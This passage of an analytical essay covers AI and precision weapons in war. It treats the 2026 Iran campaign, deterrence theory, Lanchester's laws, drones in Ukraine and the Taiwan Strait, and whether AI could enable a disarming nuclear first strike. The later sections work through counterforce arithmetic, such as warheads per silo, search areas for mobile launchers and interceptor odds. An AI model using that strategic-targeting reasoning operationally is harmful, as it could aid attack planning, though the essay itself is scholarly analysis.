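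His history is also weaker for wars with aims short of surrender, such as those of 1991 and 1999. Some writers on air power think the Iran campaign failed because the Americans let up. Small Wars Journal summarises an argument by the legal scholar Michael Schmitt that the United States didn't build on the pace of its first strikes, which gave Iran time to recover and adapt. Consistent with this, the rate fell from about 460 targets a day to about 290 after the first 12 days. But the drop is equally consistent with the Americans running short of good targets, and even faster bombing might not have reopened the strait.

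### The cost in munitions, and what China and Russia gained

In the first 100 hours, American aircraft used slightly more than 2,000 munitions on nearly 2,000 targets, or about one each. The accuracy formula predicts this ratio for weapons whose CEP is much smaller than their lethal radius. The aircraft used about 500 munitions a day, six times the rate at which American forces used JDAM kits in Afghanistan in 2001.

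Defence used up weapons too. Firing one interceptor at each of Iran's missiles would have taken 2,200 interceptors, before counting the drones. Drones also appear to have destroyed a $500 million radar in Jordan that guided American missile defences, according to the Washington Examiner. By August the war was draining American weapons stocks, Ben Ari (2026) reports in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*.

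Weapons used in the Gulf can't be used to defend Taiwan, so China could gain from the war without doing anything. In May The Washington Post reported that American intelligence officials thought the war was weakening the United States' strategic edge over China. A Pentagon spokesperson called such claims "fundamentally false". The effect will last only until the United States rebuilds its stocks, which could take years for the most complex missiles.

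China and Russia also gained more directly. Reuters reported that Iran gave ships linked to the two countries priority through the strait. Higher oil prices help Russia, an oil exporter, but hurt China, an importer. The White House said China opposed Iranian tolls in the strait, and Trump said President Xi Jinping had agreed not to send Iran military equipment. Neither China nor Russia entered the war, and both had reasons to stay out.

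The war showed how commercial AI can help one side see the other's forces. MizarVision, a Shanghai satellite company, published pictures of American aircraft and missile defences in the region, with AI labels identifying them. Iran later attacked several of the sites, though this doesn't prove that it relied on the pictures. Their publication suggests that a great power's bases may be visible to anyone who can buy satellite images.

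Some of this would probably carry over to a war between great powers. Software would speed up the planning of strikes on fixed targets, and each side would depend on keeping its target database current. The United States may have better data on China than it had on Minab, because China had been a priority for the DIA and Iran's navy had not. A capable enemy could also hit bases and radars, and China has many more missiles than Iran.

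Other parts of the war would not carry over to a conflict between great powers. American aircraft flew over Iran with few losses after destroying its air defences in days, which would be far harder against China or Russia. Iran also couldn't hit American cities. The largest difference is that Iran had no nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel could kill its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day and expect, at worst, missiles, drones and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in return. An attacker who killed the leader of a nuclear power could face nuclear retaliation, so governments that fear a similar attack now have another reason to want nuclear weapons.

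## How cheap, accurate weapons could deter an attack

In the war with Iran, the attacker had the better precision weapons, but optimists mostly focus on how such weapons could help defenders. They expect accurate weapons to make promises of defence more believable, let governments answer aggression without a ruinous war and, in large numbers, stop an invasion.

### Threats that cost little to carry out

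A threat deters only if the other side believes it. In *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, Sterbenz and Trager (2019), like Fearon, start by comparing what a government can expect to win with what the war would cost it. Suppose a government has promised to defend an ally, values the ally's freedom at 1 and has an even chance of saving it. It will fight only if the cost is below 0.5. An aggressor therefore has reason to ignore the promise if a war with crewed aircraft costs 0.6, but should believe it if drones cut the cost to 0.2.

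The political scientist Amy Zegart reached a similar conclusion after surveying 259 foreign officers at American military colleges between 2015 and 2017. According to Stanford, where she works, she argues that long wars test a government's ability to keep fighting more than its willingness to start. Drones make it cheap to keep fighting, so a threat to do so is easier to believe. Their precision also makes punishment look certain, and the target bears almost all the costs. Most theorists had held that a threat is convincing only if it is expensive to make, because a bluffer would not pay for it. Zegart thinks cheap threats may now be more convincing than expensive ones.

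She limits the claim to states with armed drones facing states without them, which excludes the United States and China. If the aggressor in the example can hit the defender's own territory, adding 0.5 to the cost of war, the total with drones rises to 0.7 and the promise is no longer believable. Sterbenz and Trager conclude that cheap drones won't do much to show resolve between equals. Governments will still need costly signals such as tripwires, small forces placed where an attack would kill soldiers and make it hard for their government to stay out. They expect a willingness to risk lives to become a stronger signal as machines take over more of the fighting.

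They also see a drawback when strong states can easily threaten weak ones. A strong state may start disputes it would once have thought not worth the trouble. It may also stake its reputation more often, which makes it harder for either side to back down.

### Limited force as a substitute for war

The legal scholars Jeremy Rabkin and John Yoo argue in their 2017 book *Striking Power* that precise weapons can replace more destructive kinds of war. A Hoover Institution essay makes the same case with examples from Ukraine and Gaza. Governments may do nothing when only a ground war can stop an aggressor, and accurate weapons give them a cheaper option. The essay accepts that this could lower the threshold for force, but argues that defenders of the international order are now too hesitant to act. It also proposes attacks on economies, such as paralysing Iran's banking system or stock market,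 as a less lethal way to coerce a government than killing thousands of its soldiers.

The argument works if the precise strike replaces a larger war, but the strike adds to the violence if the alternative was doing nothing. The same weapon can have either effect, and the American officers who would launch a drone raid but not a crewed one were choosing between a strike and no strike. The essay also assumes that the side resisting aggression has the cheaper weapons, although aggressors can buy them too.

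The American blockade of Iranian ports, a recent test of economic pressure, had not made Iran give in by the end of November 2026. A great power would be even harder to pressure, because it could attack American banks and power grids in return.

### Numbers against quality

Optimists have a better argument when the aggressor has to invade. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) think AI favours the side with more weapons over the side with better ones. A robotic aircraft needs no cockpit, ejection seat or pilot training, and an air force can store it for years like a missile.

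Their reasoning rests on a law that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War. Suppose X advanced jets fight Y simple drones, and each jet destroys enemies nine times as fast as each drone does. Taking one drone's killing rate as the unit, the losses are

dX/dt = −Y

dY/dt = −9X

As long as these conditions hold, the quantity 9X² − Y² never changes, so the side with the larger term wins. Lanchester's square law generalises this by defining a force's strength as its quality multiplied by the square of its size. Size is squared because a larger force both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to get through.

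ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won* gives a RAND example in which 950 drones defeat 300 jets that are each nine times as effective as a drone. A side's strength is its effectiveness per aircraft times the square of its numbers, so the jets have 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones have 950² = 902,500. About 304 drones survive, which is the square root of the difference.

The nine-to-one figure comes from 1945, when the German Me 262 jet had roughly that advantage over the American P-51D. The RAND researchers suspect that no side will do much better against a capable opponent. Strength in this calculation grows with the square of numbers, so the other side can cancel a nine-to-one advantage by fielding three times as many aircraft. The researchers also estimate that China's crewed J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. The same budget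 would buy 4.7 times as many robotic fighters, which multiplies strength by 22, far more than the nine needed.

The law assumes that every aircraft can shoot at every enemy from the start. If the two sides instead fight one pair at a time, a side's strength grows in proportion to its numbers, not to their square.

| | 300 jets | 950 drones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All can engage at once (square law) | 810,000 | 902,500 | Drones win with about 304 left |
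| One pair at a time (linear law) | 2,700 | 950 | Jets win with about 194 left |

Real battles fall somewhere between the two. The law also leaves out range, ammunition, surprise and shared weaknesses. Cheap drones of the same design tend to fail together, and if a jammer disables half of them, their strength falls to a quarter.

Missile exchanges at sea need a different model because the shots arrive in bursts. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* pairs Lanchester's laws with the salvo equations of the American naval officer Wayne Hughes. In a simple case, ten ships that can each stop four missiles lose nothing to a salvo of 40. If one hit disables a ship, a salvo of 50 can disable all ten. A slightly larger salvo can thus turn a failed attack into a complete success, and the side that fires first may face no reply. Large numbers of cheap weapons could therefore increase the temptation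 to strike first at ships in port or aircraft on runways.

Neither model inherently favours defenders, and an aggressor with more drones wins by the same arithmetic. The case for denial therefore depends on some other advantage for the defender, and the RAND researchers' work on hiding and finding provides part of it. They describe "fog of war machines", software that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. Combining data from many sensors into one picture is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. This gives defenders only limited protection, because software often solves typical cases well enough. But AI also can't analyse what its sensors never detected.

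Better hiding helps a defender most against an attack by sea. A launcher on a lorry can be hidden among thousands of other lorries, whereas a landing fleet has to cross open water. The fleet can still send decoy boats ahead to use up the defender's missiles.

The other two competitions affect whether a defence survives the first attack. The RAND researchers expect armies to keep setting goals centrally and letting local units decide how to reach them, because those on the front line know things that headquarters doesn't. Units that work this way can keep fighting after they lose contact with headquarters. AI could also make military networks harder to break into by removing flaws from software before anyone uses it, though an enemy who corrupted the AI would gain a great deal.

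### Ukraine's front line

Both armies in Ukraine have cheap, accurate drones in enormous numbers. In January 2026 a Latvian intelligence service attributed 70 to 80% of casualties on both sides to drones and judged that the drones made a breakthrough less likely, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026).

Ukrainian figures allow a rough check of the Latvian estimate. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives 27,829 video-recorded Russian casualties from drones in the first 25 days of October, or about 34,500 for the full month at that rate. Ukraine's general staff put the number of Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded that month at 54,400, so drones caused at least 63% of these casualties if both counts are right. Not every hit is filmed, so the Latvian estimate is plausible.

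The Russian advance has almost stopped. At its 2025 peak, Russia took 450 to 550 square kilometres a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold*. Even at that pace, it would have needed about a century to take an area the size of Ukraine. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* (2026) gives a net loss of 27 square kilometres for Russia in October 2026, as counted by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American group that maps the front. Saillofest's *Les pertes de l'armée russe ont doublé en un an* (2026) reports that in November Russia made a net gain of fewer than 20 square kilometres and suffered more than 68,000 casualties, which is more than 3,400 for each square kilometre.

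Most of these casualty figures come from Ukraine, which has reasons to overstate Russian losses. NV's *Ratio of Russian to Ukrainian losses at nearly 8-to-1, CSIS says* summarises a lower estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, of over 30,000 Russian casualties a month. But CSIS also finds that the ratio of Russian to Ukrainian casualties rose from between 2:1 and 3:1 for much of the war to nearly 8:1 in the first half of 2026. It credits Ukrainian drones, some of which use AI, for much of the change.

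Drones have also helped the attacker. In July 2025 Ukrainian soldiers reported that Russian drones were hitting two or three vehicles a day on one road near Pokrovsk, which forced the soldiers to carry supplies in on foot. At the start of 2026 Russian developers fitted drones with Starlink satellite terminals, which let them reach farther behind Ukrainian lines, according to ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Russia gained ground much faster in 2025 than in 2026, although both sides already had many drones in 2025. This suggests that the stalemate of 2026 depends as much on Ukraine's lead in using drones, and on Russia losing more soldiers than it recruits, as on the weapons.

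Weather and countermeasures can also weaken a defence that relies on precision weapons. When Russian troops attacked towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk in fog on 13 November 2026, the number of soldiers that Ukraine's drone forces hit fell from 688 the day before to 437, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*. An attacker can wait for such weather. Jamming, which made the Excalibur shell ineffective, has been less decisive against drones because operators can steer them through a fibre-optic cable. One Ukrainian company has shown a drone with a 50-kilometre spool, Forces News (2026) reports.

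The defender's advantage may not last. Ukrainian intelligence says Russia plans to expand its drone troops from 80,000 to 165,000 during 2026. Kaushal finds in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* that Russia does not yet have a coherent way to restore movement on the battlefield, but sees precise strikes to suppress defenders as part of the answer.

Heavy losses have not made Moscow stop. Rushton (2026), in *Why Russian losses in Ukraine are surging — again*, links the record losses partly to deadlines meant to produce gains during peace talks. A Ukrainian corps told him that a commander with a deadline "loses the ability to stop an unsuccessful attack". Leaders who have already sent an army into battle may also fear the political damage of admitting failure, so deterrence should be easier before a war than during one. The 2022 invasion is a poor test of whether cheap, accurate weapons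 can deter an attack, because Ukraine had few of them at the time and Moscow expected a quick victory.

When denial works on the ground, the attacker can try to hurt the defender in other ways. NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026) links Russia's losses and falling recruitment to its shift towards concentrated ballistic missile attacks on Ukrainian cities. Gartzke predicted this shift towards targeting civilians.

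### The Taiwan Strait

An army invading Taiwan would have to cross at least 130 kilometres of water. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the new commander of American forces in the Pacific, told The Washington Post that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape", with drones holding off the fleet for about a month while larger forces arrived. The Pentagon's Replicator programme had already set out to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025, but delivered only hundreds on time.

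Taiwan's preparations have also been uneven. An $11 billion American arms package, announced in December 2025, includes rocket artillery and attack drones suited to this kind of defence. But in 2026 Taiwan's legislature blocked a large defence budget for six months before passing a smaller one.

Ukraine's naval campaign is a closer comparison than its trench warfare. With hardly any navy, Ukraine used sea drones and missiles to sink or damage much of Russia's Black Sea fleet and drive the rest away from its coast. The costs are also encouraging. The Marine Corps Association's *Exquisite and Insufficient* puts the price of a Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia fires at Ukraine, at about $30,000. If air defences stop 80% of such drones, one hit takes five launches on average and costs $150,000. If they stop 95%, it takes 20 launches and costs $600,000. A large landing ship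 costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so even dozens of hits would cost far less than the ship.

But those drones fly to fixed coordinates, while ships move and shoot back. Most of the small drones that cause casualties in Ukraine couldn't cross the strait, so they would help only near the beaches. Ukraine also receives supplies overland from its allies, whereas China could cut Taiwan off. Taiwan would have to fight the first weeks with what it had stored, which makes the delays in buying weapons more serious than they would be for a country that borders an ally.

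Chinese strategists know Lanchester's law too. On 17 March 2026 PLA Daily, the newspaper of China's armed forces, published an article using it to argue for winning with swarms of cheap drones. McCauley (2026), in *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, notes that the article still leaves strategy and unexpected events to human commanders, and that China might shift spending away from expensive aircraft and ships if the idea caught on. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones. If it had three times as many drones in the battle as Taiwan, each Taiwanese drone would have to be nine times as effective as a Chinese one for the two sides to be evenly matched.

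China would still have to move soldiers, vehicles and fuel by ship, because drones can't occupy an island. If the two sides' drones cancel each other out, the fleet remains the most exposed part of the operation. This makes denial more promising in the strait than on land, provided Taiwan has hidden enough weapons before the war begins.

### Whether the attacker knows

Weapons can deter an invasion only if the attacker knows about them, although secret weapons can still stop one. Taiwan could show that it has many launchers while hiding where they are, but software is harder to show, and a rival may misjudge it.

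CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports an experiment on this problem. In 2023 the institute ran crisis games with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised a fictional nuclear power, Green, whose ally was in a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. One group received an estimate of how far Purple had built AI into its military and government. The other group knew that Purple used AI but not how. Everything else was the same, and the organisers fixed Purple's moves in advance so that the crisis always got worse.

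In the first round, players chose from 24 diplomatic, economic, informational and military responses. The two groups chose similar mixes, and neither relied on force alone. Players who didn't know about Purple's AI made more mid-level moves to probe Purple, while those who knew sent more weak signals, expecting Purple's software to notice them. In the last round, after Purple had bombed Green's bases and radars, the players who didn't know about the AI chose significantly more aggressive conventional strikes. Both groups rated the risk of nuclear escalation about equally.

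CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI inherently causes escalation. The design can't support that conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI. CSIS calls for a comparison with a rival that lacks it. With about 15 players in each group, a statistical test would detect only very large differences. The one significant result could be luck, since CSIS compared the groups in at least six ways, and six independent tests would produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time.

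The result fits the bargaining theory, in which uncertainty about a rival's strength makes agreement harder. If the result holds up, governments that want their defences to deter attacks should reveal more about what their AI does, even though this helps an enemy plan around it.

### Objections to denial, and the replies

A drone that can sink a landing ship may also be able to hit a port. Ukraine has used drones to attack bombers deep inside Russia, and Russia fires large numbers at Ukrainian cities. In December 2026 Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said his forces were shooting down 80% of Russia's newer jet-powered drones, but called the other 20% awful for air defence (Fenbert, 2026). A government that watches its neighbour build thousands of such weapons can't be sure they are for defence.

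Drones that fly 50 kilometres can defend Taiwan's beaches but can't reach the mainland, so China has little reason to fear them. They also can't hit an invasion fleet while it gathers in port, though. Longer-range weapons would strengthen Taiwan's defence but give China more reason to strike first.

Another objection is that a country able to threaten ships can also blockade a rival. China could do to Taiwan, which imports almost all its energy, what Iran did in the Strait of Hormuz. Taiwan's drones might sink a blockading warship near the coast, but that wouldn't convince shipping companies that the voyage is safe. Denial may therefore push China from invasion towards a blockade. That would still be an improvement, because a blockade works slowly and China could end it, whereas landing troops would leave little room for compromise. But a blockade could keep American and Chinese ships close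 together for months.

Finally, threatening to use cheap weapons may suggest that a government doesn't care much. Zegart replies that a government that can fight indefinitely at low cost doesn't need to show that it is willing to suffer. This argument is weaker when the opponent can raise the cost, as China could. Denial has less of this problem than punishment, because a landing fleet faces the same drones whatever China thinks of its opponent's determination, as long as someone on the island is willing to launch them. Beijing has more reason to doubt that Washington would fight a nuclear power for Taiwan than that the Taiwanese would defend their own beaches. Cheap weapons therefore deter more if Taiwan holds them before a crisis than if the United States promises to bring them.

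## Could AI make a disarming first strike possible?

Stability between nuclear rivals depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Satellites, software and accurate missiles that can find and destroy nuclear launchers threaten that capability, whereas a drone that sinks landing ships near Taiwan does not.

Counterforce strikes target an enemy's nuclear forces rather than its cities. Strategists call a counterforce attack that destroys every weapon, leaving the victim unable to retaliate, a "splendid first strike". As long as some weapons would survive, even a much stronger country has to be careful. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment gave the example of Russia on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Russia's economy is about a fifteenth the size of America's, but it can still limit what Washington does by threatening moves that raise the risk of nuclear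 war.

Governments protect their nuclear weapons by burying them under concrete, hiding them and having many of them. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a summary of their article *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that all three protections are weakening. Accurate warheads can destroy concrete silos, better sensors can find hidden launchers, and cuts since the Cold War have left fewer weapons to hit.

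### Silos

An attacker already knows where the silos are, because they can't move and satellites can photograph them. The silos used to be safe because missiles were inaccurate. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. If the warheads and silos were otherwise the same, the accuracy formula used earlier implies that CEP shrank to a fifth of its old value or less.

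Firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would still leave about 20 missiles. Firing two at each would leave about 2, with a 13% chance of destroying them all, and firing three would raise that chance to 82%. Planners used to worry that the first explosion would destroy or deflect the next warhead, an effect called fratricide. *Article Review 88* (Ludvik 2017) explains why Lieber and Press think accuracy has removed this problem. In their view, a modern warhead may fail in flight but won't miss, so the attacker needs a second one only where the first never exploded.

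Accurate warheads can also be smaller. An attacker can set one off high enough to avoid fallout and still destroy the silo. Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that this might cut civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, which would make an attack easier for leaders to consider.

AI adds little to the threat to land-based missiles, because most of that threat already comes from better guidance. The defender's best protection is to launch its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrive. Under a policy of launch on warning, it does so as soon as satellites and radars report the attack. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but a submarine near the coast could hit targets 3,000 kilometres inland in about ten minutes, by Pimpale's estimate. Leaders would probably need at least 15 minutes to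 assess the warning and give the order to launch.

The defender can also build more silos than it fills. In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) counts about 400 deployed Chinese land-based missiles and 550 launchers. An attacker who couldn't tell which launchers were empty would have to use warheads on about 150 that held no missile.

### Missiles on lorries

Russia and China carry some of their long-range missiles on large lorries, which can hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting. A nuclear warhead can easily destroy a lorry, but the attacker has to know where the lorry will be when the warhead arrives.

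Suppose a satellite spots a launcher and then loses it. If the launcher drives at 50 km/h, after t hours it can be anywhere in a circle with an area of

π × (50 × t)² square kilometres

The table assumes that one warhead wrecks any launcher within 3 kilometres. It leaves out the overlap needed to cover a circle with smaller circles, so a real strike would need more warheads than it shows.

| Time since last sighting | Farthest the launcher can be | Area it may be in | Warheads to cover the area |
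|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 1.7 km | 9 sq km | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 8.3 km | 218 sq km | at least 8 |
| 30 minutes | 25 km | about 1,960 sq km | at least 70 |

Against 100 launchers, a ten-minute delay between locating and striking them would require at least 800 warheads, and a half-hour delay at least 7,000, nearly twice as many as the United States has. The area a launcher could reach grows with the square of the delay, so software that cut the delay to a third would cut the area to a ninth. Launchers mostly keep to roads, which makes the real area smaller. An attacker who could watch a launcher continuously and redirect the warhead in flight would not need to target the whole area.

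AI suits the search for mobile missiles because American satellites and aircraft already collect more data than analysts can examine. Winter-Levy notes that China has also paraded its launchers through Beijing, so there are many pictures for training software to recognise them. Lieber and Press mapped how well sensors could cover North Korea's roads and concluded that its mobile missiles were vulnerable. Ludvik points out that they admit in a footnote that this result doesn't apply directly to much larger countries such as Russia and China.

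False alarms are a serious problem in a large country. Suppose the software recognises 99% of launchers and mistakes one ordinary lorry in a thousand for a launcher. In a country with 100 launchers and a million lorries, it would flag 99 launchers and 1,000 lorries as launchers. A second kind of sensor, such as one that picks up radio signals, could rule out most of the lorries, but the defender could then put transmitters on decoys.

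A defender has other countermeasures that are just as simple, such as hanging netting over roads, building dummy launchers, and moving the real ones at night and under cloud. Driving the launchers at 70 km/h instead of 50 almost doubles the area an attacker has to cover. In a war the defender could also attack the satellites themselves. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) adds that an attacker must track all the launchers at once, pass their positions to the strike forces, and hit the launchers before they move.

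Russia and China normally keep their mobile missile launchers in garrisons, where an attacker can find them as easily as silos. A surprise attack in peacetime would therefore need little tracking. Hiding protects the launchers only if the government has sent them out in time, so the level of alert matters as much as the quality of the attacker's software.

### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar and most other signals, so navies mostly listen for them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have collided with each other underwater. A submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in about 155,000 square kilometres of sea a day after its pursuer loses it.

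AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues. Sonar might record a sound, a magnetic sensor might pick up a steel hull, and a radar satellite might detect a slight wake on the surface. Each clue might be too weak on its own, but software could compare thousands of them. Underwater drones could then follow whatever the software found.

The obstacles to finding submarines are partly physical. Small underwater drones have limited battery power and can't easily report what they find without being detected. Covering even part of an ocean would take an enormous number of them, some in waters where the other side could remove them. Submarines can also release decoys that play recordings of their sounds. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

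In one worrying precedent, the US Navy trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea for periods of the Cold War, according to Lieber and Press. Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy thinks the United States still could not have carried out a disarming first strike, because it would have had to destroy the silos and mobile launchers at the same moment. It is uncertain how vulnerable submarines are today. Ludvik notes that navies keep the relevant data secret, so Lieber and Press had to rely on Cold War evidence.

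China is more exposed than the United States because it has only six missile submarines, all of the Jin class, each with up to 12 missiles. Like British submarines, these pass through known narrow waters to reach the open ocean. But they may not need to go that far, because the Pentagon estimates that China has replaced its older submarine missiles with longer-range ones (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*). The longer range lets a submarine stay closer to home, where China's navy can protect it.

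### Why 99% may not be enough

An attacker with a high chance of destroying each launcher may still fail to destroy them all. If there are 100 launchers and the attacker has an independent chance q of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all of them is q¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
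| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

Even at 99.9%, the attacker runs a one-in-ten risk of retaliation. A single surviving submarine would be far worse than a surviving lorry, because it may carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

In practice, the outcomes would not be independent. The same software would look for every launcher, so one trick that fooled it could save many of them. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the software finds every launcher and a 10% chance that a new kind of decoy fools it and 50 launchers escape. On average 5 launchers still survive, as in the table's first row, but the attacker now has a 90% chance of complete success.

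A president told that the system is "95% effective" would need to know which of these two situations applied, but the attacker couldn't find out by experiment. Tests can show how often one warhead works, but nobody can rehearse an attack on another country's whole arsenal, and the defender would have worked hardest to hide the most dangerous errors.

Strategists disagree about the value of a first strike that destroys only part of an enemy's arsenal. On the classic view of nuclear deterrence, destroying 90% of Russia's weapons would be almost pointless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, reply that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that a country's threats to escalate are more believable if it expects to suffer less. On their view, AI could matter even if it didn't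 make a first strike perfect.

According to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a chapter from a 2023 symposium, the most optimistic participants in the debate think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is enough. Past crises give this view some support. Ludvik notes that great powers have considered disarming strikes on small nuclear states, whose arsenals were never secure, but none of those crises ended in a strike.

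### What missile defence adds

Missile defence could make up for an imperfect first strike by stopping the few missiles that survive. According to Pimpale, the United States has only 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting its target. If their misses are independent, the interceptors would work well against a handful of warheads but poorly against more.

| What arrives | Interceptors fired at each object | Warheads that get through, on average |
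|---|---|---|
| 5 warheads | 8 | 0.01 |
| 5 warheads and 15 decoys | 2 | 1 |
| 50 warheads | 1 at most | 26 |

A defence too weak to matter against a full attack could therefore stop most of the missiles that survived a first strike, unless they carried decoys. In space, a cheap decoy can look like a warhead to radar and heat sensors. AI might learn to tell them apart, but it would have to train on data from the rival's tests, and the rival could change how its decoys behaved in those tests to mislead it.

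Building a much larger missile defense system would be slow and expensive. Winter-Levy cites discussions of an American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might block North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A country facing better defenses could also develop weapons that bypass them. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to cross an ocean by itself.

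### How much a lead in AI would change

Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think nuclear deterrence will probably survive AI. The attacker has to solve every problem at once, while the defender needs only a few weapons to get through and can often protect them with netting and decoys. Leaders may also hesitate to use such an advantage. The United States didn't attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly, which lasted several years after 1945. Lalwani doubts that a president would launch a nuclear war because an AI system claimed to know where every Chinese weapon was.

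Pimpale thinks a large lead in AI could break deterrence, and imagines the United States or China well ahead of the other between 2032 and 2038. In this scenario, AI reads satellite pictures and also does much of the engineering that makes satellites, guidance systems and interceptors slow and expensive to develop. The leading country could then afford thousands of cheap ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 more in orbit. It would attack in peacetime, while the rival's mobile launchers were in garrison and most of its submarines in port, and rely on the interceptors to stop the surviving missiles. Pimpale estimates that the preparations would take two to five years once the lead was large enough.

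AI software has already advanced faster than this scenario assumes. Pimpale expected models to handle software tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s, but by late 2026 they often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Factories, rocket launches and flight tests are harder to speed up. Pimpale accepts that at some point even an unlimited intelligence would have to wait for experimental results.

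The weakest part of the plan is its reliance on surprise. A hundred thousand interceptors in orbit would be hard to miss, even if disguised as something harmless, such as data centres in space. A suspicious rival could send its launchers onto the roads and more submarines to sea, removing the conditions that made the attack look feasible. Pimpale argues that the country with better AI could respond to each countermeasure faster than its rival could invent new ones. That may be true of software, but it is less obviously true of camouflage netting and dummy lorries, which a much poorer country can produce in large numbers.

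The number of warheads required is another obstacle. Pimpale recounts a 2006 plan by Lieber and Press for an American strike on Russia that needed 2,890 warheads for 799 aim points, more than three quarters of the current American stockpile. That would leave few for China. Greater accuracy has probably reduced the number needed since then, but a country that disarmed one rival would still have to worry about the other.

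Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that AI can help the side hiding its forces as well as the side looking for them. In Lalwani's summary of his view, software could plan deception well enough to offset better surveillance. This resembles the "fog of war machines" that other RAND researchers propose for conventional armies. Geist also thinks some tracking problems may be too hard for any computer. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. His caution seems right, because typical cases of a problem may be solvable even if the problem is NP-hard, as combining sensor data is.

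Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether one country's advantage grows faster than its rivals can adapt. If it does, a dangerous period begins, and the very fast AI progress that some forecasters expect would make such periods more likely. Rivals could see a country deploy new sensors across an ocean or build a vast missile shield, but they could not see it improve its software for analysing existing satellite pictures, so they could become vulnerable without knowing it.

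### How fear of a first strike can destabilize

A government can't see how good a rival's software is, so it may guard against a disarming strike that the rival couldn't carry out. It could respond by building more weapons. If an attacker's chance of destroying each launcher rises from 95% to 99%, a country with 100 launchers would expect one to survive instead of five, and it would need 500 launchers to get back to five. The rival may see this expansion as preparation for an attack and build more weapons too.

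A government can also protect its silo-based missiles by launching them on warning of an attack, but that leaves only minutes to decide whether the warning is real, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile. Or the government can give officers in the field authority to launch in case an attack kills the leadership or cuts its communications. That makes retaliation more certain, but it also increases the number of people who could start a nuclear war by mistake. Winter-Levy points out that driving launchers faster and contacting them less often also raise the risk of accidents.

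Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon until 2024, argues that this fear affects how governments use AI. In his view, the more confident a government is in its second-strike forces, the less likely it is to take risks with AI in its nuclear systems. A government that expects to be able to strike back has little reason to let software speed up its response, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders within minutes might accept automatic launch or nuclear-armed drones despite their dangers.

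Horowitz adds that people often expect too much of a technology at first, trust it too little after it disappoints them, and with experience come to expect what it can actually do. He thinks the first stage is the most dangerous for strategic stability, because militaries may rely on software that isn't ready or believe that it gives them an advantage they don't have. By his argument, the most dangerous case would be a government that doubts its own arsenal and overrates AI.

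The theory fits some cases better than others. American officials have been unenthusiastic about AI in core nuclear systems, and the US Air Force chose to keep a crew on its new B-21 bomber. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, whose arsenals are more vulnerable, would find automation more tempting. But Russia, which has one of the world's two largest arsenals, has pursued Poseidon and discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. He attributes this to Russia's conventional weakness, which makes it depend more on nuclear weapons. That is plausible, but it means confidence in a second strike isn't the only factor.

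Automation can also relieve pressure to fire early. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Accounts of how it worked differ, but according to Pimpale it passed the launch decision to officers in a bunker. Leaders who trusted such a system could wait to see whether a warning was false. Horowitz says there isn't yet enough evidence to test claims about AI's effect on strategic stability, including his own theory.

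### American, Russian and Chinese forces after New START

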